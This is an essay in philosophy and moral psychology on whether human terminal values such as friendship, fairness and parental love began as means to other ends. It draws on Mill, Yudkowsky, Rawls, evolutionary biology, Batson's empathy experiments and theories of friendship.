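# Did most human terminal values begin as means to other ends?

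## What would it mean to drop every desire that began as a means?

People can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it only as a means. Money is the usual example. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money starts out no more desirable than a pile of pebbles, since all its worth lies in what it buys. Yet some people come to want money itself. They would rather have it than spend it, and they want more of it even as their interest in what it could buy fades. Mill explained this by association. Money helps satisfy so many other desires that people come to desire it in its own right. He said much the same of power, fame and virtue. He thought life would be poor without this process, and he counted the acquired ends as "part of happiness".

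Evolution or learning may also have made people value friendship, fairness, curiosity and beauty for their own sake because each led to something else. If so, someone who thinks carefully about what to want has to decide whether that origin matters.

### Terminal and instrumental values

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because they expect it to lead to something else they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, illustrates the difference in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a person who wants to give penicillin to their sister, who has pneumonia, so that she will live. If the person learned that penicillin would kill her, they would fight to keep it away from her. Their wish that she live does not depend on a belief about what else her living would lead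 to.

A simple model of decision makes the difference exact. An ideal decision-maker assigns a utility U(o) to each possible outcome o, and scores each action a by its expected utility, summing over the outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. In Yudkowsky's example, the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin is not in U, and its value comes entirely from the probabilities, so new facts about the drug could eliminate that value without changing what the person ultimately wants. Mill's lover of money has come to value money for itself, so money is now in U and will stay there whatever he learns about what it can buy.

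Human minds do not separate terminal and instrumental values as neatly as the model does. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel much alike to the person who believes them, and that people probably do not store the whole history of how they came to value things. This would make it hard to sort desires by origin.

### Two procedures for reflection

A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought more and were more like the person they wish to be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should carry out a version of this that covers all of humanity. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. There is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the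 proposal, extends the idea beyond missing facts to arguments a person hasn't considered and things they don't know about themselves. For example, someone bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they agree. The philosopher John Rawls proposed seeking it as a method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. The person starts with considered judgments, made when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, then looks for principles that would explain them and revises one or the other where they conflict. In the "wide" form that Rawls favoured, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background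 theories from fields such as psychology and biology. Facts about where values came from can therefore enter the process as one consideration among many.

### The argument

The worry about origins can take the form of a short argument:

1. Nearly all human ends have an instrumental origin.
2. Sound reflection discards every desire of instrumental origin.
3. So sound reflection leaves almost nothing.

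A procedure that follows premise 2 is an origin filter. It discards every desire that began as a means, even one the person now holds for its own sake.

No standard account of reflection contains premise 2. Yudkowsky extrapolates what people would want after changes in what they know, how long they think and what they are like. He also lets them decide which of their desires should count, but they do so by whether they approve of a desire, not by how it began. He comes closest to a test of origin in a case where Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred believes he is protecting other people, but he made up that reason because he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred would reject it if he hated Steve less. The source of the desire matters here as a clue to what Fred would later think of it. Rawls's method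 excludes judgments affected by fear, hesitation or self-interest, but it keeps a calm and confident judgment that friendship matters, whatever first made friendship attractive.

The closest thing to an outright statement of the argument is in the LessWrong comments on *Uncategories and empty categories*, a post by PhilGoetz. PhilGoetz was objecting to the project of improving human thinking by removing people's errors and keeping their values. The only way PhilGoetz knew to do this was to trace all values back to the terminal ones, keep those, and discard the instrumental ones. But PhilGoetz argued that everything people consciously value would then turn out to be instrumental, because it all goes back to the spread of genes. One commenter replied that the cause of people's values made no difference to what those values were. When another brought up what people would want on reflection and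 with full information, PhilGoetz asked for a reference to any such method that could find consistent values without going back to terminal ones.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows why someone might be drawn to premise 2. A person who wants chocolate pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. The person takes the keys back out and doesn't miss the desire to carry them. Driving to the shop anyway would seem confused. If friendship is like the car keys, keeping it after its purpose has gone seems equally confused.

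However, the example supports only a weaker claim than premise 2. The wish for the keys was still only a means when the news came on. An origin filter also removes desires that began as means but no longer are, and the example doesn't cover those.

A better case for removing these desires appears in the replies to *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal ...*, in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people distinguish instrumental from terminal values in a muddled way. Ngo suggested that people start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them, and that the strategies then become values too. One reply compared the strategies to a company's staff. The founders hire people to help and intend to dismiss anyone who stops helping, but dismissal proves difficult, and eventually the staff push the founders around. If the founders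 could press a button that kept all the company's resources for its original purposes, with no downside, it seems they should.

It seems they should at the founding, but people usually reflect on their values long after that. Someone who already loves their friends for their own sake would lose something they care about by pressing the button. They could disregard that loss only by assuming that only their early values count, which is very close to premise 2.

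### Three senses of "instrumental origin"

Whether the two premises are believable depends on what "instrumental origin" means, and it can mean at least three things.

A value has an instrumental origin in the evolutionary sense if natural selection favoured it for its effects on survival and reproduction. The LessWrong wiki entry *Subgoal stomp* treats health, social status and curiosity as values that served the spread of genes and that people now want as ends. These values could have this origin even if no one had ever pursued them as means to anything.

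In the learned sense, a desire began as a means if a person or animal came to value something because it had led to reward. A dog can come to delight in the sight of its lead because the lead has often come before a walk, without the dog having planned anything.

A desire began as a means in the deliberate sense if a person took up an aim believing it would lead to something else they wanted. The wiki entry *Terminal Value* gives the example of a student who works for good grades only to get a job. Such a desire is psychologically instrumental, and it lasts only as long as the belief behind it. Mill's lover of money fits this sense at first, because he sought money in order to spend it. He then came to want money for its own sake through association, a kind of learning.

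Premise 1, that nearly all human ends have an instrumental origin, is most plausible in the evolutionary and learned senses. Selection and experience shaped human motives, so it would be surprising if most of those motives had never been useful for anything. But a commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that people often don't grow fond of jobs they do for the pay, and that they sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, even if they had no particular purpose in trying it. The premise is hard to believe in the deliberate sense, because small children want company and sweet food well before they could work out what either is good for.

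Premise 2, that sound reflection discards such desires, follows roughly the reverse pattern. It is most plausible in the deliberate sense, because there the original end was the person's own. The driver wanted chocolate, and can see that the keys no longer help. In the evolutionary sense, the person never had an original end like the chocolate. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people do not aim to spread their genes and regularly trade that off against other things. The LessWrong post *Ethics is not geometry* makes the related point that although selection favoured a liking for sex because sex led to children, we do not say that a couple who use contraception are in error. Someone who gave up curiosity because it had stopped spreading their genes would be giving up something they want for the sake of a goal they never had.

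The argument has a problem if "instrumental origin" has the same meaning throughout. Premise 2 is doubtful on the evolutionary reading, and premise 1 is doubtful on the deliberate reading. The learned reading probably gives the argument its best chance, because a great many values may have a history of reward, and the reward mattered to the individual who got it, as the chocolate mattered to the driver.

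### Six test values and Frankena's list

Friendship, fairness, curiosity, beauty, relief from pain, and the love of money are useful test cases because they seem to differ in how they began and in how willing people would be to give them up.

Friendship and fairness bring obvious benefits to those who practise them, so it is easy to tell a story in which people first valued them for those benefits. Curiosity produces useful knowledge, though people also pursue questions whose answers are of no use to them. It is much less clear what end beauty would have originally served, and premise 1 may not apply to it at all.

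The learned and evolutionary senses of "began as a means" differ most clearly in the case of relief from pain. Selection clearly favoured wanting it because it helped survival and reproduction, but it is an innate reward, which the brain treats as reinforcing without having learned to. An origin filter that removed only desires learned as means would keep the wish to be out of pain, while one that removed desires that evolved as means would discard it, which is hard to accept. The love of money, by contrast, has the clearest beginning as a means, and many people would be glad to be rid of it. A good account of reflection should explain why it seems easier to give up than friendship, or show that it isn't.

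The philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things good in themselves suggests how much is at stake beyond these six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces the list and remarks that almost any philosopher who has taken up the question will find their own answer somewhere on it. Its eighteen entries include life, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, aesthetic experience, virtue, love and friendship, just distribution, achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Being good for its own sake is not quite the same as being wanted for its own sake, but people do want nearly all of these things for their own sake.

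Dropping every desire that a person first adopted deliberately as a means would remove little from Frankena's list. Some people would stop valuing power or reputation, because they first sought them for the advantages they bring. If we instead dropped every desire that evolved as a means to survival or reproduction, it is hard to name an entry that would clearly remain. Health directly affects survival, love and cooperation help people raise children, and pleasure steers animals towards food and mates.

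Losing terminal values would also remove the reasons for wanting things as means. The same encyclopedia entry explains derivative goods with the example of someone who keeps asking "What's good about that?" Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. The questions have to end at something good in its own right, which makes the earlier things good. Desires have a similar structure. A person who discarded every terminal value would have no reason left to want car keys, grades or penicillin.

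### Possible replies

One reply is to deny premise 1 by arguing, value by value, that friendship, curiosity or the sense of beauty did not begin as a means, or did so only in a sense that doesn't affect whether to keep it. Much of that dispute is empirical.

Another option is to deny premise 2 and hold that a desire's origin gives no reason to drop it, or gives one only in certain cases. Anyone who does this still needs some other way to decide which desires reflection should remove, since hardly anyone would want to keep Fred's wish to kill Steve.

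The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and drop every desire that began as a means. For some people that might mean living only for pleasure and relief from pain, provided those two didn't also begin as means. PhilGoetz went further and classed "human terminal values" as an empty category, like spirits and Platonic forms.

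## Is a value that evolved because it was useful an instrumental value?

PhilGoetz counted everything people consciously value as instrumental because all of it can be traced back to the spread of genes. That tracing may well be correct, but whether it makes the values instrumental depends on how a value's evolutionary explanation relates to what the person holding it wants.

### Function and object

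Biologists' standard way of keeping the two apart is the distinction the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in 1961 between proximate and ultimate causes. A proximate cause is an immediate influence on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is a historical explanation of why the organism has that trait and not another, usually in terms of natural selection. Mayr's main example was bird migration. To understand it fully, biologists need to know how birds time their journeys and find their way, and also what advantage migrating gave them. Mayr thought that many quarrels in biology arose because one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011, *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*).

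In 1963 the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the subject more finely, into four questions about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what it contributes to survival. This helps because "ultimate cause" is ambiguous. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends giving up the term because Mayr used it mainly for historical causes, while many later biologists use it for adaptive function.

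A mother, for example, gets up at night because her baby is crying and she wants the baby to be comfortable. Hormones and months of contact with the baby help explain why she wants this. The evolutionary function of her love is to leave more copies of her genes, since parents who looked after their young tended to have more surviving descendants. Although genes help explain why she loves the baby, the object of her love is the baby, and a full description of what she wants could leave genes out.

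Laland and colleagues argue that Mayr's distinction fits migration better than it fits many other traits. Migrating does not change the seasons, so influence runs only from the environment to the bird. The peacock's tail, by contrast, evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, and their preference evolved along with it. A proximate cause of the peahen's choice is therefore also part of the ultimate explanation of the tail. Some human values may have evolved in a similar loop. If people already dislike cheats and punish them, being fair is an advantage, and selection may then strengthen the dislike. In that case, it would be hard to argue that the reproductive advantage came first and the value was added to serve it. Even in such a loop, though, a preference's function (what it evolved to do) is distinct from its object (what the animal wants). A peahen choosing a mate probably does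 not want grandchildren, even if her preference evolved because it led to more of them.

### Why selection built many rewards

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky tries to explain why people didn't evolve to want to spread their genes and work out for themselves how to do it.

Yudkowsky grants that a creature could have reproduction as its only terminal value. It would eat because it believed that food would help it reproduce, and it would give up sweets if they began to get in the way. It would have no use for sex with contraception. People sometimes object that an animal without a separate drive to eat would starve, but Yudkowsky answers that it would eat because it wanted to reproduce and knew that starving would prevent this.

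An animal that aimed at fitness would do badly unless it knew a great deal. Selection favours inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations, including copies passed on by close relatives. Nobody had this concept before the twentieth century, and biologists have only recently understood the range of things that contribute to it, such as trading favours and costly displays. An engineer could give the animal the concept and a library of strategies at birth, but selection modifies what already exists and cannot redesign a whole brain at once.

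Animals could already learn from reward. An animal cannot foresee that eating sugary fruit in autumn will put on the fat it needs to survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. But if apples taste good, it can learn how to get more of them, because the taste follows the behaviour closely enough for the animal to learn from it. Over many generations, animals that liked the taste tended to leave more offspring. In this way, selection could attach separate rewards to many things that tended to help, including food, sex, nest-building, alliances and helping siblings.

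When human ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to get what already rewarded them. This required a much smaller change than replacing all those rewards with one explicit aim. According to Yudkowsky, this is how natural selection's single criterion was "splintered into a thousand shards of desire".

His main evidence is contraception. People who use it know that sex is very unlikely to lead to children, and they want sex anyway. If they wanted it only as a means to children, they should have stopped wanting it, just as the driver stopped wanting to carry the car keys after hearing about the earthquake. This is good evidence that the desire for sex does not depend on a belief that sex will spread one's genes. It doesn't show what these people do want, which could be pleasure, closeness or the particular person. It also doesn't show that they are indifferent to having children,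 since many of them want children later.

The account of how planning was added to reward learning is harder to check, and Yudkowsky argues for it mostly from what selection could and couldn't easily do. The point about values doesn't depend on all of it. A psychologically instrumental desire rests on a belief about results, and parents loved their children for thousands of generations before anyone had the idea of inclusive fitness, so they cannot have loved them as a means to it. Some people did want heirs, and a king might have valued his son only as an heir. In that case, having an heir was the king's own end, and we would hesitate to call his attitude to the boy love.

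### What happens when the belief changes

The decision model from *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* offers a more general test of whether a value is instrumental. Penicillin was worth giving only because it raised the sister's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. If her sibling came to believe that penicillin lowered her chance from 0.9 to 0.3, the sibling would no longer want to give it, but would still assign her life a utility of 1.

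The same test can be run on parental love. Suppose that an expensive treatment would raise a sick child's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9, and that the child, if it survives, has a 0.8 chance of having children of its own. Consider a parent who wants only descendants through this child, and who gives that outcome a utility of 1:

EU(treat) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

EU(don't treat) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

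The parent then learns that the child can never have children. Both figures fall to zero, so this parent no longer has any reason to pay for the treatment. For a parent who wants the child to live, the figures are still 0.9 and 0.3. Most parents would surely be of the second sort, and would be appalled by the first. Adoptive parents also love their children, knowing from the start that the children carry none of their genes.

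The test needs care because a terminal value can be outweighed without disappearing. Yudkowsky imagines that saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would withhold the penicillin, but he would also "go off and cry for a while". Her life still matters to him, whereas the driver who puts back the car keys has nothing to regret.

An instrumental desire can also outlast the belief behind it for a time. In Yudkowsky's model, instrumental values are shortcuts that save a planner from working out every consequence each time. Someone who needs to drive usually treats getting into the car as good without thinking further, but they do think further in unusual cases, and would reject a way of getting in that wrecked the car. Since people don't recalculate constantly, a desire that persists for an afternoon after they learn it doesn't serve the expected end may be a leftover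 shortcut, but one that persists through years of full awareness, as love for an adopted child does, is much more likely to be terminal.

### The case for calling every value a proxy

From a wider point of view, even this love looks like a stand-in for something else. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes values as "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from the psychologist Donald T. Campbell. If an animal eats poisonous berries and dies, natural selection has removed it directly. But an animal that finds the berries bitter spits them out before they can kill it. Its sense of taste does the selecting that death would otherwise have done, but earlier and with much less harm.

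More elaborate selectors evolved on top of simple ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush. Heylighen thinks human intuitions about beauty, fairness and importance also have roots in old biological instincts. On his account, a creature's instinctive values together form an internal representation of the selection pressures it faces.

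Heylighen compares this representation to the measures people use as substitutes for what they care about, such as test scores. A score is meant to track how much a student understands. When teachers teach to the test, the score no longer tracks this reliably, and a sensible school cares about the understanding rather than the score. Evolved selectors can fail too, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous. The comparison suggests a strong form of PhilGoetz's argument. If friendship is to fitness as the score is to understanding, someone who keeps valuing friendship where it no longer serves fitness seems to be making the same mistake as a teacher who teaches to the test.

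Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, come even closer to PhilGoetz's wording. They write that a biological agent's terminal goal is self-persistence, by which they mean surviving long enough to replicate. They class everything else an organism does to stay alive as instrumental. Their example is a bacterium that moves towards food and regulates its temperature, acidity and balance of water and salts.

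Their account is less helpful to an origin filter than it first appears, because they deny that organisms maximise this goal. A lineage either persists or it doesn't, and lineages with very different ways of life can persist. They quote the remark that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers", and hold that there is no fact about which of the two is better. This standard therefore gives a person no reason to give up friendship for something that would leave more descendants.

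Selection has no mind, and many people would conclude that it therefore has no ends for our values to serve. This reply to the proxy view has two weaknesses. First, we can say what a heart is for without supposing that anyone designed it, and a defender of the proxy view can say in the same modest sense that love is for reproduction. Second, the reply depends too much on there being no designer. If we discovered that some intelligent being had bred humans to spread their genes as widely as possible, selection would have had a mind behind it, and the reply would fail. Yet parents who heard the news would still have no reason to conclude that they had only ever loved their children as a means.

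A value is instrumental for a person only if the person holds it for the sake of the end it serves. Two families might introduce a son and a daughter in the hope of merging their firms, and the couple might fall in love. Unlike evolution, the families have a plan, and for them the match is a means. The couple don't love each other for the sake of the merger, so if both firms go bankrupt, the families' plan fails but the couple still have their reasons for loving each other.

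The comparison with test scores also fails here, because the school wanted understanding and used the score to measure it, while hardly anyone has ever wanted inclusive fitness. Some evolved proxies do stand in for things we want. People want to avoid being poisoned, so learning that a bitter drink is harmless gives them a good reason to disregard the taste. But learning that a friendship won't lead to more descendants gives them no such reason to stop valuing it. An evolutionary history might still discredit a value in some other way, as debunking arguments try to show.

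### Finding out whether a desire is a means now

If a desire is instrumental when a person holds it for the sake of another end, that person may not be the best judge of which of their desires are instrumental. Psychological egoists believe that all concern for others is ultimately a means to benefit oneself. If they are right, a parent could sincerely report loving a child for the child's own sake and be mistaken.

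Yudkowsky considers a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only because believing that he is well makes her happy. Yudkowsky asks about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, and the philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice most. Yudkowsky objects that this confuses the expected utility of an action with the utility of an outcome. Any chooser in his model takes the action with the highest expected utility, so her choice doesn't show whether the outcome she cared about was her son's survival or her own state of mind. The philosopher's argument for egoism therefore fails, but egoism could still be true, since she might have jumped to escape an unbearable moment of horror.

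The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle such questions by experiment, using a method described in In-Mind's article *Altruism*. When a behaviour could serve either of two goals, observing it once doesn't show which one the person is ultimately pursuing. The experimenter therefore changes the situation so that the behaviour is no longer the best way to reach one of the goals. For example, if a student is still interested after the grades are in, a better grade was not the student's ultimate goal.

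In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues used this method on empathy. Women watched on a monitor as Elaine, a character the researchers had invented, appeared to receive uncomfortable electric shocks. Some had read that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which the researchers expected to make them feel empathy for her. Others had read that she was very different. When Elaine seemed especially sensitive to the shocks, the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the women knew they would have to keep watching if they refused, and the others knew they could leave. According to *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification*, a person who mainly wants to end her own distress should help less when she can leave, while one who wants Elaine to be better off should help just as often, since leaving does nothing for Elaine.

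The proportions who offered to take the shocks were:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine described as similar | 91% | 82% |
| Elaine described as different | 18% | 64% |

An easy exit greatly reduced helping among the women who thought Elaine was unlike them, but not among those who thought she was like them. Each group had only eleven women, so the gap between 91% and 82% is one person. However, researchers have run more than half a dozen experiments with the same design, and according to In-Mind the pattern has been consistent.

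A woman who leaves the room may still expect to feel guilty that evening, or worry about what the experimenter thinks of her. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list further experiments in which Batson's group tested social disapproval, guilt and shame as explanations and found against each of them. According to McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe (2022), in *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation*, the 1986 test of disapproval by Fultz and colleagues addressed the possibility that empathy works by making people afraid of looking selfish. Cialdini and colleagues were impressed by this record but suggested a rival explanation, that people who empathise with someone come to see part of themselves in that person, in which case helping would not be purely for the other's sake.

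It is also uncertain how reliably empathy leads to generosity. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports on a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another who has no say. Some of the deciders were asked to take the other person's perspective, using the kind of exercise common in empathy research. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, they gave no more than the other deciders. This is a reason not to assume that the Elaine result holds wherever people feel for someone else, though a recipient in a dictator game may not need anything, whereas Elaine was in pain. It is not evidence that people who do help have selfish motives.

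The experiments make it fairly likely that some people sometimes want a stranger to be better off, and not merely as a way to stop feeling bad. They cannot rule out every possible selfish motive.

### Would selection have favoured altruistic motives?

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson thought Batson's experiments had left the question open, so in *Unto Others* (1998) they turned to evolution for further evidence. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, reconstructs their argument in detail and rejects it. They all use "ultimate desires" to mean desires for something for its own sake. This use of "ultimate" is confusing alongside Mayr's, because an ultimate desire is part of the proximate explanation of what a person does.

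Sober and Wilson focus on parental care, which everyone agrees selection favoured. They compare two motives that could lead parents to provide it. An altruistic parent wants the child to do well for its own sake. A hedonistic parent wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. They also consider parents with both kinds of motive. They see no reason to think that altruism would have been less available to selection than hedonism, or would have taken more energy to run, and they give four arguments that it would have been more reliable.

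Sober and Wilson give two reasons why a hedonistic parent, who helps a child only to feel better, would be unreliable. The parent's distress would sometimes fail to appear when the child was in trouble, and it would have to be strong enough to outweigh every competing pleasure, which would take some "tricky engineering". Stich answers both arguments with the example of fear. People could have evolved a plain desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. They evolved fear instead, which works well enough even though it must be far stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of a stubbed toe.

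Sober and Wilson also argue that having two motives for parental care is safer than having one, just as a spacecraft is safer with a backup system. Stich agrees that backups help, but points out that they have drawbacks and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. People have only one heart and one liver, for example. Sober and Wilson don't show that the benefits of a second motive would have outweighed its drawbacks.

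Stich takes their remaining argument much more seriously. A hedonistic parent helps because they believe something like "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad". They might stop believing this if they helped and felt no better, or if they adopted a mistaken theory about their own feelings. The wish to help would then disappear, just as the wish to give penicillin can. If selection had produced hedonistic parents, children's lives would be at risk because their care would depend on a belief that is easily lost. A parent who wants the child's welfare for its own sake doesn't need the belief.

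Stich replies that the link need not be an ordinary belief. Minds also seem to contain belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that evidence hardly changes and introspection doesn't reveal. His best-known example is grammar. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers rely on internal rules of grammar, and a speaker can be quite wrong about those rules without speaking any differently. Selection might have fixed the link between helping one's child and feeling better as a state of this kind. The parent would then want to help as dependably as an altruist does, but still as a means to feeling better. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled this out, and he seems to be right.

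His reply also shows a limit of the test of changing beliefs. If a desire survives when the person learns that its object will not bring some further benefit, the desire may be terminal, or it may depend on a link that learning cannot change. This difference may matter less for reflection than for psychology. Suppose a parent's wish to help rests on a fixed link of Stich's kind. The parent will still want to help even after becoming convinced that helping will bring no relief. A procedure that only gave people more information and time to think would leave that desire in place, just as it would leave the altruist's. Removing the desire would require altering the parent's mind in some other way.

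In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson proposes that concern for strangers may be an extension of parental care, which in humans is flexible enough to include other people's children and even pets. A person who sits up all night with a sick dog is acting on a disposition that evolved for the care of offspring. If the person wants only the dog's recovery, the desire is terminal, even though the disposition behind it evolved because it was useful.

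In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013), Stich still argued that it is "far from clear" that people have such desires at all. But if the egoists are right, parents look after their children to gain pleasure or escape distress, still not to spread their genes. That would support PhilGoetz's conclusion in a different way, because love and friendship would be means to ends that lie in the person's own feelings.

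## Did friendship and fairness begin as ways of securing benefits?

Selection could favour parental love because children carry their parents' genes. Most friends, and most of the people we try to treat fairly, are not relatives, so biologists have looked for ways in which being loyal or fair benefited the person who acted that way. If there was such a benefit, premise 1 of the argument for an origin filter holds for both values, at least in the evolutionary sense.

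### Favours returned

The biologist Robert Trivers (1971) showed in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* how helping a stranger could benefit the helper. In his example, a drowning man has a one-half chance of dying if nobody goes in after him. A rescuer has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning, and if the rescuer drowns, so does the man. If the two never meet again, the rescuer gains nothing from taking the risk. But if they later change places, with the same odds, each has exchanged a one-half chance of death for two one-in-twenty chances, or about one in ten altogether.

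The general condition is simple. Let c be the cost of helping, b the benefit to the person helped, and w the probability that the helper will later need the same help and get it. Helping pays if

w × b > c

In the drowning case, c is 0.05. The benefit b is 0.45, because the rescue lowers the drowning person's chance of death from 0.5 to 0.05. So the rescue is worth the risk if w is greater than 0.05/0.45, or one in nine. The threshold is low because help often benefits someone in trouble far more than it harms the helper.

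The man who was saved from drowning, however, does best if he stays on the bank when his rescuer needs help. Tooby and Cosmides explain in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996) that reciprocity survives only if helpers notice who fails to return help and stop helping them. Reciprocity also has trouble getting started, since a lone helper does worse than the people around him who never reciprocate. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that it could have begun with favours that took almost no effort. Someone walking back to camp loses little by letting a lost companion follow, and a small reward from the companion makes the same favour more likely next time.

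### Friends do not keep accounts

If friendship were reciprocity of this kind, friends should keep track of what they give and get. *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships* (Clark and Mills, 1979) distinguishes exchange relationships, in which people give benefits in return for benefits, from communal relationships, in which they give benefits because the other person needs them.

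Clark and Mills found that people who wanted an exchange relationship liked a partner more if the partner returned a favour, while people who wanted a communal relationship liked the partner less for it. To study this, researchers have to make strangers expect one kind of relationship or the other. In *Reactions to a Request for a Benefit in Communal and Exchange Relationships*, women students worked on a vocabulary task while watching another woman on a monitor. Some heard that she was married with a child and lived far from the university, which made a friendship unlikely. Others heard that she was new there and knew few people.

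Later experiments compared strangers with people who were already friends. *The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) describes one in which pairs worked together for a reward they could split equally or by contribution. Strangers typically used pens of different colours so they could see who had done what, while friends generally didn't. In a similar experiment, strangers often checked a light that showed how much their partner had contributed, and friends checked it much less.

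Tooby and Cosmides observe that many people get angry when they hear that friendship is an exchange of favours, enjoy helping friends without expecting anything back, and take it as a bad sign if a friend insists on repaying them at once. Some theorists reply that this is a front and that people do keep count. Sharing a pen could be a display for the friend's benefit, though it is harder to see what ignoring a light would display. People may also keep a rough count over years that a short experiment would miss. Still, if friendship were only strict reciprocity, friends should watch each other's contributions at least as closely as strangers do, because they have more at stake.

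### The banker's paradox

Tooby and Cosmides propose a different benefit. They start from the common complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. There is some basis for this, since the person who most needs a loan is also the least likely to repay it. Hunter-gatherers would have faced the same problem when deciding whom to help. Someone with a broken leg needed help badly but had little to offer, and might die before returning the favour. A companion who gave help only as an investment would do better to help someone healthy. Holding out a branch to a drowning man might still be worthwhile, because it takes little effort and he will be as useful as ever tomorrow, but nursing him through months of illness usually would not be.

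Selection would then seem to favour deserting people just when they most needed help. Anyone who could avoid being deserted would have had a large advantage, perhaps larger than any gained by trading favours in good times.

One way to get help when you fall ill is to be hard to replace. Suppose a woman gets 10 units of benefit a year from Zoe and 6 from Yann. Others in the camp could supply 9 of Zoe's 10 units, but nobody else can do what Yann does. The woman would lose only 1 unit a year if Zoe died but 6 if Yann did, so if both fall ill she has more reason to nurse Yann, even though Zoe gives her more. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expected people to want others to value them as individuals, to look for groups that lack what they can offer, and to be jealous of newcomers with the same talents. They knew of no experiments on these traits and relied on familiar facts, such as how often people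 praise someone by calling them irreplaceable.

A person who would be lost without you has a strong interest in keeping you alive. That makes them valuable to you, so you gain an interest in keeping them alive, which in turn makes you more valuable to them. Tooby and Cosmides think that a slight initial preference can grow in this way into a very strong attachment. They also point out that people have time for only a few close friends, so the main danger is that nobody will care what happens to you, rather than that a friend will fail to repay a favour. They conclude that people should take a "spontaneous pleasure" in helping their friends, without looking for anything in return.

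Tooby and Cosmides's theory explains why friends don't keep track of favours better than reciprocity does. However, they already knew how friends behave when they built the theory, so its fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

### Friends as allies

DeScioli and Kurzban agree that friendship isn't a form of trade, but they think its benefit was support in quarrels. The side with more supporters usually wins a conflict, so it helps to have allies before one starts. They illustrate this with a game in which each of three players picks one of the others. If two players pick each other, they get ½ each and the third gets −1. If no two players do, everyone gets 0. Helping one player means harming another, so you can't choose a side just by repaying favours when two people who have both been good to you quarrel. A better rule is to side with whoever would be more likely to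 side with you. To follow it, you need to know how your friends rank you among their other friends.

DeScioli and Kurzban tested this on 54 students, 49 people in a Philadelphia park and 182 people online. Each participant ranked their ten closest friends and divided 100 points among them according to closeness. The best friend got nearly a quarter of the points, compared with the 10 points each friend would have received in an equal split. Participants divided the points more evenly when they imagined that their friends would see the result.

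The participants also rated each friend on similarity, intelligence, the benefits the friend brought them and other factors, and estimated where that friend would rank them. This estimate was the best predictor of how the participant ranked the friend. With the other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the estimate multiplied the odds of a higher ranking by about 5.4 among the students, 2.2 in the park and 3.4 online. The same rise in benefits received multiplied the odds by between 1.6 and 1.8.

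The researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs about where they stood with their friends, so the influence could run the other way. People may assume that the friends they love most love them back. The result also fits the banker's paradox about as well as it fits the alliance account, since on both accounts people should value those who value them. DeScioli and Kurzban describe it as consistent with Tooby and Cosmides's idea of a self-reinforcing process. The result does count against the view that people choose their closest friends mainly for the benefits those friends provide.

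### Do close bonds help animals survive?

We can't observe whether friends kept our ancestors alive, but biologists can follow other primates from birth to death. *Social influences on survival and reproduction* (Alberts, 2018) reviews more than four decades of such work on baboons in Kenya's Amboseli basin, where only about half of females born alive reach the typical age of first reproduction.

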